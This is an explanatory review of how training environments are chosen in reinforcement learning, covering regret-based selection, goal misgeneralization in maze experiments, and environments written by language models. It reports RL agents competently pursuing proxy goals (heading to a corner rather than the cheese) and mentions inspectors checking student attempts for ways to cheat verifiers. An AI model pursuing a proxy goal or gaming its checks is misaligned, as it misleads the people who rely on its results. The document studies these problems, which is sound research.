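# Training environments written by language models and code: do regret-based and distribution-based theories still apply?

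## Training environments with free parameters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. These surroundings are the training environment. Agents trained in only one environment tend to overfit, meaning they learn its quirks and fail in slightly different ones. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, counts this among the major hurdles for such agents. Researchers therefore train agents on many variations of an environment, which a person or an algorithm has to choose.

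Researchers developed most of the theory about that choice with templates in mind, such as a maze whose walls can move or a race track whose bends can change. In the last few years, language models have begun to write whole environments as code, and neural networks have begun to simulate them frame by frame. The set of possible environments is then very different from a template with a few adjustable parameters, and it is not obvious that the theory still applies.

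### The mouse and the cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which a mouse starts somewhere in a walled grid and moves one square at a time. The mouse earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the cheese, which sits in the top-left corner in nearly every maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had earlier built a maze with the cheese in the upper right for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based on an idea they credit to the researcher Evan Hubinger.

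The mouse's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities for its next move. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, cheese on the first move is worth 1, and cheese on the eleventh move is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Since mazes and policies can both involve chance, the usual measure is the expected return, V.

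The standard formal model here is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has seven parts: the actions A, the observations O, the states S (where the mouse, the walls and the cheese are), a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, an observation function I that determines what the mouse sees, the reward function R, and the discount factor γ. "Partially observable" means the mouse may see only the few squares in front of it.

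A POMDP leaves nothing open. The walls are where they are. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, added an eighth item, a set Θ of free parameters, and let the transition function depend on it:

T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

where Δ(S) stands for the probability distributions over states. Their name for the result is an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. In the maze, where the mouse lands after a step to the right depends on its square, on the move, and on θ, because θ fixes whether a wall is in the way. Now choose a value of θ. T becomes a function of state and action alone, and what remains is an ordinary POMDP, M_θ, on which any standard learning algorithm can run. A fully specified environment of this sort is a level, and the agent in training is the student.

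In their definition, Dennis and colleagues let θ change at every time step. Their example is a simulated robot with extra forces pushing on it, so one setting of the environment is a sequence of forces. Later authors mostly choose θ once per episode and let it determine the starting state as well, as Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) do in *TRACED*. That is the natural reading for a maze, where θ lays out the walls and places the mouse and the cheese, and the rules of movement apply from then on.

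The other detail is whether the student can see θ. Samvelyan notes that if θ is part of the observation, the process becomes a contextual Markov decision process. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main results that the policy observes the level. If a mouse cannot see the cheese, it has to search for it, and a search order that is quick in one maze is slow in another, so no single policy is best in all of them.

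### Which levels, and how often

A hand-written maze generator determines at once which mazes are possible and how often each one appears. In a UPOMDP, Θ is the set of possible levels, and a separate probability distribution over Θ determines how often each level appears.

Dennis and colleagues motivate the split between parameters and their distribution with a warehouse robot that must pick objects out of a bin. A developer may not know how objects typically lie in real bins or how often they stack, but does know that objects have positions. The developer can therefore name the positions as free parameters and leave their distribution to an algorithm.

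The distribution matters a great deal because Θ is usually enormous. A maze of a hundred squares, each either wall or floor, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 10³⁰, even before the cheese is placed. *PACE* (2026) notes that the student can only observe a small subset of the levels. Two laboratories could therefore use the same Θ with different distributions and train very different mice. But a distribution can only vary the free parameters, so if the position of the cheese is not one of them, no distribution over Θ can change it.

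Domain randomization, the simplest way to choose levels, draws them from a fixed distribution, often the uniform one, regardless of what the student can do. A student trained this way learns to maximize expected value, its average return over that distribution. Uniform sampling has a known weakness in mazes, because randomly placed blocks rarely line up into walls. Unsupervised environment design automatically chooses levels to suit the student's current policy. Dennis and colleagues define it as a function from a policy to a distribution over settings of the free parameters. Domain randomization is the special case in which that distribution does not depend on the policy.

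What should such a function look for? Low return is the obvious candidate and a poor one, since the surest way to keep a mouse from its cheese is to wall the cheese in. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues proposed, looks for regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the best return anyone could achieve there minus the return π gets:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

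The calculation below uses two mazes, with γ = 0.9. In the first, the cheese is in the corner and the mouse can reach it on its eleventh move. In the second, the cheese is off the route to the corner and the mouse can reach it on its fifth move.

| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Return of "go to the cheese" | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Return of "go to the corner" | 0.35 | 0 |
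| Regret of "go to the cheese" | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of "go to the corner" | 0 | 0.66 |

Regret is zero in the corner maze because no mouse can do better than 0.35, even though that return is low compared with 0.66. A maze with the cheese bricked up would also show zero regret, because its best achievable return is zero. Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, shown in the first row of the table. A shortest-path calculation gives this value for a small maze, but Cho and colleagues call the equivalent infeasible in complex domains.

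### Two goals that fit the same training

"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning that it rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by whether they separate the two goals. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return more than C below the best possible under the intended goal.

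Moving the cheese out of the corner usually produces a distinguishing level. If the cheese lies in the only corridor that leads to the corner, however, a corner-bound mouse collects it on the way and loses no reward, so the level is non-distinguishing. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, some corner-bound mice miss it and others do not. This level counts as distinguishing because the definition requires only that some of them lose reward. A maze with unreachable cheese is non-distinguishing because every policy scores zero and is therefore optimal.

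Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose α = 0. Every training maze then resembles the left-hand column of the table. The cheese-seeking mouse and the corner-seeking mouse earn the same return in each maze, so weighting the mazes differently changes nothing. Both mice also have zero regret in every maze, so regret doesn't distinguish them either. A learning algorithm that sees only rewards from these levels therefore has no basis for preferring one mouse to the other. To explain what breaks the tie, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to the model's inductive biases (which rules it learns most readily) and to accidents such as the random initial values of its parameters.

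A small positive α breaks the tie in favor of the cheese-seeker, but only slightly. If the distinguishing mazes all resemble the right-hand column, the cheese-seeker's average return is 0.66α higher than the corner-seeker's. If one maze in a thousand is distinguishing, the difference is 0.00066, which imperfect training can easily miss.

Experiments support this. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper-right corner and then scattered the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, performance on scattered cheese improved, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end, placing it at random in just 2% of the training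 levels greatly improved the results. The percentage needed varies between environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner maze, but only about 1% in a variant where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is wrong, because even a person who had seen only the training levels could not tell whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines.

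The mouse's failure is called goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to follow an expert around a course of coloured spheres. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. Under their definition, the agent's behaviour must fit the proxy goal and not the intended one, and the agent must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires. It does not need an inner representation of a goal.

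A distinguishing level can be absent from training because it lies outside Θ, or because it lies inside Θ but the distribution gives it almost no weight. Better selection can fix only the second problem, and only if the reward in the newly chosen level is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this correctness as an assumption.

### Templates, programs and learned simulators

Θ is just a letter, and authors have put very different things behind it.

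In the template case, θ is a short vector of numbers, or a random seed that a hand-written generator expands into a maze. The set of possible values is often finite, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, and almost every value gives an environment that runs. With an explicit vector, levels can also usefully be treated as neighbours. Adding one obstacle, for example, gives a slightly harder version of the same level. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) bases its training method on this, linking levels into a graph in which each edge is a small edit or a small increase in some parameter. Neighbouring seeds, such as 41 and 42, give unrelated mazes. Samvelyan's MiniHack, a sandbox made from the computer game NetHack, is somewhat closer to a language. A few lines of its level-description format can draw two rivers of lava, water or ice, place two monsters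 at random and turn 5% of the floor into trees, but they can't change the rules of NetHack.

When levels are programs, even the rules can vary. In *COvolve* (2026), Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5.2, write each level as Python code. Their formal section still illustrates Θ with the number and position of obstacles and the size of the grid, but they vary the whole program, which can introduce objects and mechanics that no one listed beforehand. Programs lack three conveniences of ordinary parameters. Many candidate programs crash, or run but contain no reachable goal, so Sygkounas and colleagues check their mazes with handcrafted feasibility tests. Programs with nearly identical text can also behave very differently, since changing one character can change everything. Finally, there is no uniform distribution over an infinite list of programs. Limiting their length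 makes one possible, but nearly every draw from it would be gibberish.

In practice, the language model generates the levels, producing level θ with probability P(θ | c) given its prompt and context c. This partly undoes the separation that Dennis and colleagues introduced. A program that the model almost never writes is formally in Θ, but the student is unlikely to train on it.

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts the next observation from the previous ones and the student's action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention generative environment models and world models of this type among the places where one could train in distinguishing levels. The natural candidates for θ are the prompt that sets the scene and the random numbers that the network draws as it runs. The original definition accommodates both, since it lets parameters change at every step. If θ fixes all the random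 draws, the best achievable return becomes that of a player who knows every random outcome in advance, which makes regret look larger. If the draws are left as ordinary chance inside T, θ is only the prompt. In both cases, no file lists the position of the walls, so one has to examine a level to find out whether it is distinguishing.

The definition of the reward function has changed. Dennis and colleagues define it as R: S → ℝ, which does not depend on θ, and Cho and colleagues state that all levels share it. Moving the cheese does not change this function, because the cheese's position is part of the state. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier work on environment design used one fixed task, and they vary the task along with the level. A task in their system is a small finite-state machine that gives a reward when events happen in order,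 such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Random pairings of tasks and levels often make no sense, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level without doors. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Sygkounas and colleagues, and Liu and Chen now use definitions in which both the reward and the transitions can depend on θ.

The change in notation is small but important. When all levels share one reward, "the intended goal" means the same thing in every maze, and we can check in any level whether the mouse loses reward by seeking the corner. When each level has its own reward, that reward can also differ from what the designer wanted.

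The best-known claims about choosing levels come from work on templated environments with one trusted reward. Two examples are that minimizing worst-case regret protects against proxy goals and that training on a fixed distribution can allow them. Which of these claims still hold when Θ is the set of Python programs, or the prompts and random draws of a learned simulator?

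## How models write training environments

Whether those claims still hold depends partly on which programs language models write in practice and which of those programs are used to train a student. Most systems follow similar steps to turn a prompt into a training level.

### One level from prompt to training

In an invented example, a research group wants the mouse to learn to open gates. In their prompt, they ask for a grid maze in Python, list the functions every maze must contain, include two working mazes, and add that the mouse now solves 95% of mazes that have no gates. The whole prompt is the context c in the generator distribution P(θ | c).

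The model first writes a description in ordinary language, in which a gate blocks the corridor to the cheese and a lever in a side room opens it. It then turns the description into code. The function "reset" places the mouse, the gate, the lever and the cheese. Another function, "step", takes the mouse's move and returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the episode is over. The model therefore writes both the transition function T and the reward function R in the same file.

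Next, the pipeline runs the file, which crashes because the code uses the lever's position before defining it. The pipeline sends the error message back to the model, and the model's second version runs. A filter then searches for a sequence of moves that reaches the cheese and finds none, because the lever is behind the gate that it opens. After another revision, the search finds a 14-move solution.

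Neither check would catch a subtler mistake. If the gate opened whenever the mouse stood anywhere in the lever's row, the maze would run and have a solution, but the mouse wouldn't learn to use levers.

In training, the mouse reaches the cheese in 3 of 16 attempts at the level. The group puts that result into the next prompt and asks for an easier gate maze. The student's performance now affects the distribution of levels, so this is unsupervised environment design as Dennis and colleagues define it. Without the feedback, it would be domain randomization, even though a language model wrote every level.

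Many published systems have free-form code or feedback from the student, but not both. The evidence for each therefore comes largely from different experiments.

### From configurations to scenes

In *EnvGen* (2024), the language model received a description of a game and filled in a configuration, a structured list of settings for the existing simulator, instead of writing the environment's program. The researchers trained a small agent in the resulting environments, tested it in the original game and gave the results to the model, which then changed the settings to exercise the agent's weaker skills. In two games, Crafter (a simplified relative of Minecraft) and Heist, this worked better than training for longer in the original environments. An agent with fewer than 5 million parameters outperformed an agent that was a large language model.

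In *Eurekaverse* (2024), a language model writes programs that build terrain for legged robots. A program can describe terrain that no predefined list of settings covers, but the physics of walking on it stays the same.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) applies the idea to whole three-dimensional scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. A coding agent called SimCoder receives a request, such as one for a medieval village street, and writes code that places the houses, barrels and villagers. One verifier checks whether objects collide, float or lie out of bounds. A second, a model that can process images, scores how well screenshots match the request. In one maze, the first verifier found five collisions, and the second gave a score of 1 out of 5 because containers blocked every path. SimCoder removed the surplus containers and saved the procedure as a reusable skill.

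The researchers measured what each component contributed, using nine test scenes and a quality scale from 0 to 1. A plain coding agent scored 0.16. Giving it tools that people had designed for placing and inspecting objects raised the score to 0.45, the largest single improvement. The verifiers added another 0.10, and letting the agent save its own tools and skills added 0.21.

SimCoder then turns the finished scene into a navigation task by choosing a start and a goal on the engine's map of walkable ground, which guarantees that a route exists. The students are language models that store lessons in a memory. On 329 held-out episodes, this training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success at finding a named type of object from 0% to 14.62%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 22.56% to 31.59%. With the number of training episodes fixed at 200, increasing the number of scenes from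 1 to 30 improved the larger model's success rate by 5.5 percentage points.

In the best-known result from *SimWorld Studio*, an agent whose environments became harder as it improved reached 90% success on an external benchmark, compared with 72% for an agent trained at a fixed difficulty and 50% for an untrained agent. But this experiment made little use of SimCoder's freedom to write scenes. Difficulty varied only in path length and obstacle density, which were combined into eight levels, and the agent moved up a level when its success rate passed a threshold. The 18-point gain over fixed difficulty is good evidence for adjusting a template's two parameters as the agent improves, but much weaker evidence about feedback to a generator that can change anything.

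*Octax* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) gave a language model more control over a much smaller machine. CHIP-8 is a virtual computer from the 1970s with a black-and-white display of 64 by 32 pixels and a 16-key pad. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a complete shooting game for it, using a compiler's error messages to revise the code until it compiled. The pipeline also generated the Python functions that read the score and decide when the game is over. A second version of the game added time limits, and a third added moving targets. Agents scored 10, 9 and 8 on the three versions, so difficulty increased in the intended order. However, none of the pipeline's seven steps uses the agent's results, and the demonstration is small, with only three versions of one game.

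### Environments for language-model agents

When the student is itself a language model, it acts by writing text, and a level can be a puzzle or a simulated online shop. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 puzzle environments by hand. Each has a text template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier that checks answers. The sorting environment, for example, generates a list of numbers and compares the student's answer with the output of a sorting program.

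Each environment also has its own difficulty level, such as the length of the list, which *RLVE* adjusts separately. Training begins at difficulty 0. The algorithm draws each problem's difficulty uniformly from a range and tracks the student's accuracy at the top. Once the student has made enough attempts at the top difficulty and its accuracy there reaches a threshold (90% in the sorting example), the algorithm raises the top by one. It also raises the bottom when the range becomes too wide.

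The difficulty is adjusted because a problem the student always or never solves gives the learning algorithm no mix of successes and failures to compare. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fixed difficulty ranges. With difficulties 0 to 1, the model mastered every problem and stopped learning. With 0 to 100, only a small share of the problems were useful. A single well-chosen range would not have worked for a large collection of environments either, because after 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top difficulty varied from 0 to 12 between environments.

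Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and accuracy on 50 held-out environments rose with each increase in the number of environments. Training on all 400 environments improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.37 percentage points across six reasoning benchmarks and took about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing that model's original training for 3,600 GPU hours added only 0.49 points.

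Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand after first trying leading language models. They found it hard to get unambiguous instructions, valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle unexpected answers. The models also struggled to exploit cases where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, one hand-written environment picks a function, differentiates it and has the student integrate the result, so the verifier never has to integrate. Zeng and colleagues describe their attempts with models as preliminary, so the failure doesn't show that models can't write such environments.

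Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Agent World Model* by splitting the work into stages. They started with 100 popular website domain names, which GPT-5 expanded into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, the model wrote ten tasks a user might request. It then created a database with the tables those tasks need, added sample records, and wrote a Python program of tools that read and change the database. Finally, for each task, it wrote code that compares the database before and after the student's attempt. The student calls the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software.

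At each stage, the pipeline runs the new component and returns any error to the model, up to five times. The database, sample-data and tool-code stages had success rates of 87 to 88%, and a component needed about 1.13 attempts on average. The pipeline produced 1,000 environments, with an average of 35 tools and 1,985 lines of code each, for about $57 per 100 environments.

Environments that run can still have bugs. When Wang and colleagues had two other language models inspect 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but by the models' estimates, bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible. During training, environment errors interrupted only about 4% of attempts.

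Wang and colleagues trained students on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks with different tasks. The 8-billion-parameter student's score on BFCLv3, a test of function calling, rose from 53.83 to 65.94. Its success rate on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers, rose from 6.70% to 11.17%. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, it rose from 26.44% to 33.45%, but training on EnvScaler, a rival collection of 191 environments, produced 39.39%. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with that benchmark. Their own student also got worse at a part of BFCLv3 that tests for hallucination, perhaps because the training reward encouraged tool use and penalized refusals. Training a smaller student on only 10 environments left it much worse than no training, while training on 100 helped substantially and training on 526 helped further.

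These environments do not strictly fit the formal definition of a UPOMDP, in which all levels share the same states, actions and observations, and θ changes the transitions. In *Agent World Model*, each environment has its own database and tools, and so its own states and actions. Treating every action as text that names a tool and its inputs restores a common action space, and the shared protocol already works roughly this way. The generator gets no feedback from the student's results, so in environment-design terms Wang and colleagues' method is domain randomization over programs.

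### What laboratories report

Laboratories that train large models use pipelines similar to that of *Agent World Model*, which came from a university and a software company. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one such pipeline. An agent receives a task category, such as travel planning, along with a command line and a search tool. It gathers data from the internet into a database and writes functions that serve as tools. It then proposes a simple task and writes two programs, one that solves the task and one that verifies answers. The solver may use the tools but can't read the database directly, the same restriction the student faces.

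If the verifier rejects the solver's answer, the agent changes either program until they agree. Even then, both programs may still be based on a misreading of the request. The agent then makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding tools where necessary. One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities or restaurants, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A suitable plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check, which is the kind of asymmetry that Zeng and colleagues struggled to get from language models.

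After filtering, DeepSeek kept 1,827 synthesized environments with 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks in its report. The other tasks use real tools such as search engines and code repositories. The finished model scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe, whose tools it hadn't encountered in reinforcement learning. That score reflects all of the model's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the synthesized environments.

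*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained to build environments. DeepSeek rewards the model for constructing tasks that are difficult and free of critical flaws. For coding tasks, one agent checks that a software project can run in an isolated container and designs the tests. Another sets up the environment, tests it and removes traces of the solution. Several agents attempt the task, and an inspector reviews their attempts for errors and for ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the environment and the checks start again. Results from later training runs trigger further audits.

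DeepSeek attributes essentially all of its model's gains in this phase of training to better data and environments together, because the learning algorithm stayed the same.

DeepSeek's newer pipeline starts from real work, including public code repositories and the sessions and failures that employees and partners send back. *Agent-World* (2026) similarly takes its themes from the specifications of real tool servers, then has one agent collect matching databases and another write and test the tools. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) builds some coding environments from raw sources and makes others by modifying verified ones, for instance by setting a new task or inserting a fault. *Micius-Flash* (2026) begins with semiconductor engineering scenarios that experts have reviewed. Starting from real material makes the levels more relevant but ties them to work that somebody has already done.

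*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods on a five-step ladder by how much people still have to supply while the model learns. The table below similarly compares individual parts of an environment.

| System | Layout and starting state | Dynamics | Goal | Reward and ending | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EnvGen* | Model fills in settings | Existing game | Existing game | Existing game | Game and configuration format |
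| *SimWorld Studio* | Model writes scene code | Unreal Engine physics | Model picks a place or object | Distance to target | Engine, objects, basic tools, agent interface |
| *Octax* | Model writes game code | Model writes game code | Human description, with harder versions | Model writes both functions | CHIP-8 machine, display, keys |
| *Agent World Model* | Model writes database | Model writes tools | Model writes tasks | Model writes checks and judges success; people set reward values and turn limit | 100 seed names, database software, protocol |
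| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Model collects data | Model writes tools | Model writes tasks | Model writes verifier | Sandbox, limits on the solver |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, coding tasks | Model picks a starting point in real work | Existing software project | Model writes task | Model writes tests | Rules for choosing projects, container |
| *RLVE* | Hand-written generator | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written verifier | Everything except the current difficulty |

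### What limits the space in practice

The set of levels that a particular system can give its student is much smaller than the unlimited set of programs one can write in Python.

The engine is one limit on the environments a model can write. *SimWorld Studio* can arrange a street in countless ways, but the street still obeys Unreal Engine's physics. *Octax* uses CHIP-8 programs, which have at most 3,584 bytes of memory, or 28,672 bits, so there are at most 2²⁸⁶⁷² possible programs, or about 10⁸⁶³¹. That number is finite, but it is far larger than the 10³⁰ mazes of a hundred squares, and too large for anyone to list every program.

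The interface and the designers' other choices exclude whole kinds of level that a Python program could represent. *Agent World Model* leaves out clicking through web pages, because the student can act only through tools. It also leaves out logging in, which a person usually handles in real use, and situations where the right response is to refuse. Its filter keeps only applications that create, read, update and delete records, which excludes news sites and encyclopedias.

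Program length and run time impose further limits. Wang and colleagues found that some environments needed more than 3,000 lines, which the model had trouble writing without first planning the tools. Each training step ran 1,024 copies of environments at once, and the student had at most 20 turns per attempt. A task that needs 21 turns can be valid but impossible to complete in training. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried the tasks with a limit of 20 steps, it ran out of steps on 13.7% of them.

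Finally, the validity filter determines which of the remaining programs reach the student. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that there is much less work on measuring diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world. Filters therefore tend to be better at rejecting broken levels than at detecting when working levels are too similar. Wang and colleagues address this by removing near-duplicate scenarios and capping the most common categories.

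A filter can also depend on the student's ability. DeepSeek kept a task for *DeepSeek-V3.2* only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p, and attempts are independent, the task survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 1%, that is about 63%, and for p = 0.1%, it is under 10%. Yet each of these tasks comes with a program that passes the verifier, so the filter removes tasks with a known solution as well as any faulty ones. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a task that the student always fails has a regret of 1, the highest possible.

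## The case for choosing environments by worst-case regret

Supporters of worst-case regret would keep the solvable tasks that DeepSeek's filter drops, because the student's regret is highest on those tasks. Dennis and colleagues argued in 2020 that selecting by regret produces levels that are hard but solvable, and that a student with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argued in 2025 that low worst-case regret also rules out proxy goals, which training on a fixed distribution can leave in place.

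### Random levels and impossible levels

In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated, each square of a 13-by-13 grid is blocked with probability 25%, independently of its neighbours, so blocks rarely line up to form a barrier. The chance that a given row forms a barrier with exactly one gap is 13 × 0.25¹² × 0.75, or about one in 1.7 million. A mouse trained on such mazes can do well by heading for the cheese and stepping around an occasional block, so it has little need to learn to search corridors.

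An adversary that tries to minimize the student's return does best by making the level impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze by selecting levels for low return instead of high regret. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored had cheese the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of the corner-cheese mazes their generator produced. Mice trained this way performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

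Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing with a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary could twist the robot's joints, and the adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once a return-minimizing adversary had full strength, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. A regret-maximizing adversary with the same strength kept the task feasible.

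Regret avoids both problems. It is zero in an impossible maze and in one the student has mastered, so an adversary that maximizes regret has to find solvable levels that the student handles badly.

### PAIRED's three players

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) replaces the unknown best achievable return with the return of a second agent, the antagonist. The antagonist learns the same task as the student, which is called the protagonist. A neural network called the adversary builds the levels.

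In the maze experiments, the adversary first places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the finished maze several times, and the algorithm estimates regret as

antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

If the antagonist's best return is 0.66 and the protagonist averages 0.20, the regret estimate is 0.46. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If the adversary builds an impossible maze, both agents score zero, so the estimate is zero and the adversary gets no reward. In practice, Dennis and colleagues found that the protagonist and antagonist learned more complex behaviour when they trained on the ordinary reward and only the adversary trained on regret.

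The adversary also has an incentive to start with easy levels. With γ = 0.9, a maze that the antagonist solves in five moves and the protagonist never solves has a regret of 0.66. If the antagonist needs eleven moves, the regret is only 0.35. The adversary therefore gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret disappears and the adversary has to build a harder one, so the protagonist gets a curriculum without anyone designing it by hand.

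Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, where the agents could see only a five-by-five patch of squares. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained by domain randomization solved neither. These are averages over five training runs with ten trials each. PAIRED's agents did much better than the others, but they were still far from robust, since they failed the harder maze about four times in five.

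In theory, PAIRED ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the adversary and the antagonist also coordinate to respond as well as possible to the protagonist, we can treat them as one player in a zero-sum game whose payoff is regret, and the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes worst-case regret. Without coordination, the guarantee is weaker. The protagonist could copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium it does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, but the antagonist might be mediocre.

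Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and often doesn't. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports two ways in which PAIRED falls short of its theory. In mazes, the adversary must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and it often settles on a narrow range of designs too early. In a car-racing game, the adversary found tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly. The protagonist never recovered, and after five million steps it still couldn't drive simple round tracks. Mediratta and colleagues fixed much of this by rewarding variety in the players' choices and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist. With these changes, PAIRED matched or exceeded the best methods of the time on several benchmarks.

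### Success wherever success is possible

The argument for regret is older than reinforcement learning. Decision theorists study "decisions under ignorance", in which a person knows the possible situations and the payoff of each choice in each one, but not how likely each situation is. Dennis and colleagues point out that a designer who can name the free parameters but not their distribution faces such a decision, and that three classical rules for making it correspond to three ways of choosing levels.

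Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all situations as equally likely, which corresponds to uniform domain randomization. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option with the best worst payoff, which corresponds to training against a return-minimizing adversary. Leonard Savage's rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which corresponds to PAIRED.

Dennis and colleagues compare the rules with two small examples. In both, a return of 75 or more is a success and a return of 0 or less is a failure. In the two-level example, the idle policy returns 0 in both levels, while the active policy returns 100 in one level and −1 in the other, where no policy can succeed. In the five-level example, the steady policy returns 75 in every level. Each of five risky policies returns 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four.

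| Rule | Levels used in training | Choice with two levels | Choice with five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Drawn uniformly | Active (average 49.5 against 0) | Risky (average 80 against 75) |
| Maximin (Wald) | Lowest return | Idle (worst return 0 against −1) | Steady (worst return 75 against 0) |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Highest regret | Active (worst regret 1 against 100) | Steady (worst regret 25 against 100) |

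Minimax regret is the only rule that selects the policy that succeeds wherever possible in both examples. In the five-level example, maximizing expected value never selects the steady policy, whatever the weights. The steady policy's expected score is always 75, while the expected scores of the five risky policies average 80, so at least one of them is always higher.

The general theorem needs a clear separation between success and failure. Suppose that every success gives a return between S_min and S_max, that every failure gives a return between F_min and F_max, and that F_max is below S_min. The spread within each class must be smaller than the gap between the classes:

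S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max

F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max

Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Then every policy that minimizes worst-case regret also succeeds in all of those levels. The always-successful policy's regret is at most the spread within a class, which is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in a solvable level has regret there at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the lowest worst-case regret.

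These conditions are easy to break. In the mouse's maze with γ = 0.9, a success on the first move is worth 0.65 more than one on the eleventh, which is worth only 0.35 more than failure. With γ = 0.999 and at most 128 moves, the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, every success is worth at least 0.88 and the condition holds. The maze reward that Dennis and colleagues used falls from almost 1 for an immediate success to 0.1 for a success on the last permitted step, so it doesn't meet the conditions of their own theorem. When the conditions fail, a student might give up on a long maze, where failure adds little regret, to save time in short ones. This can happen only if the student has to do worse on one level to do better on another. A student that sees the whole maze doesn't have to, because it can take the best route in each. Later work still relies on the theorem, and *Improving Regret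 Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* repeats it with the condition on rewards.

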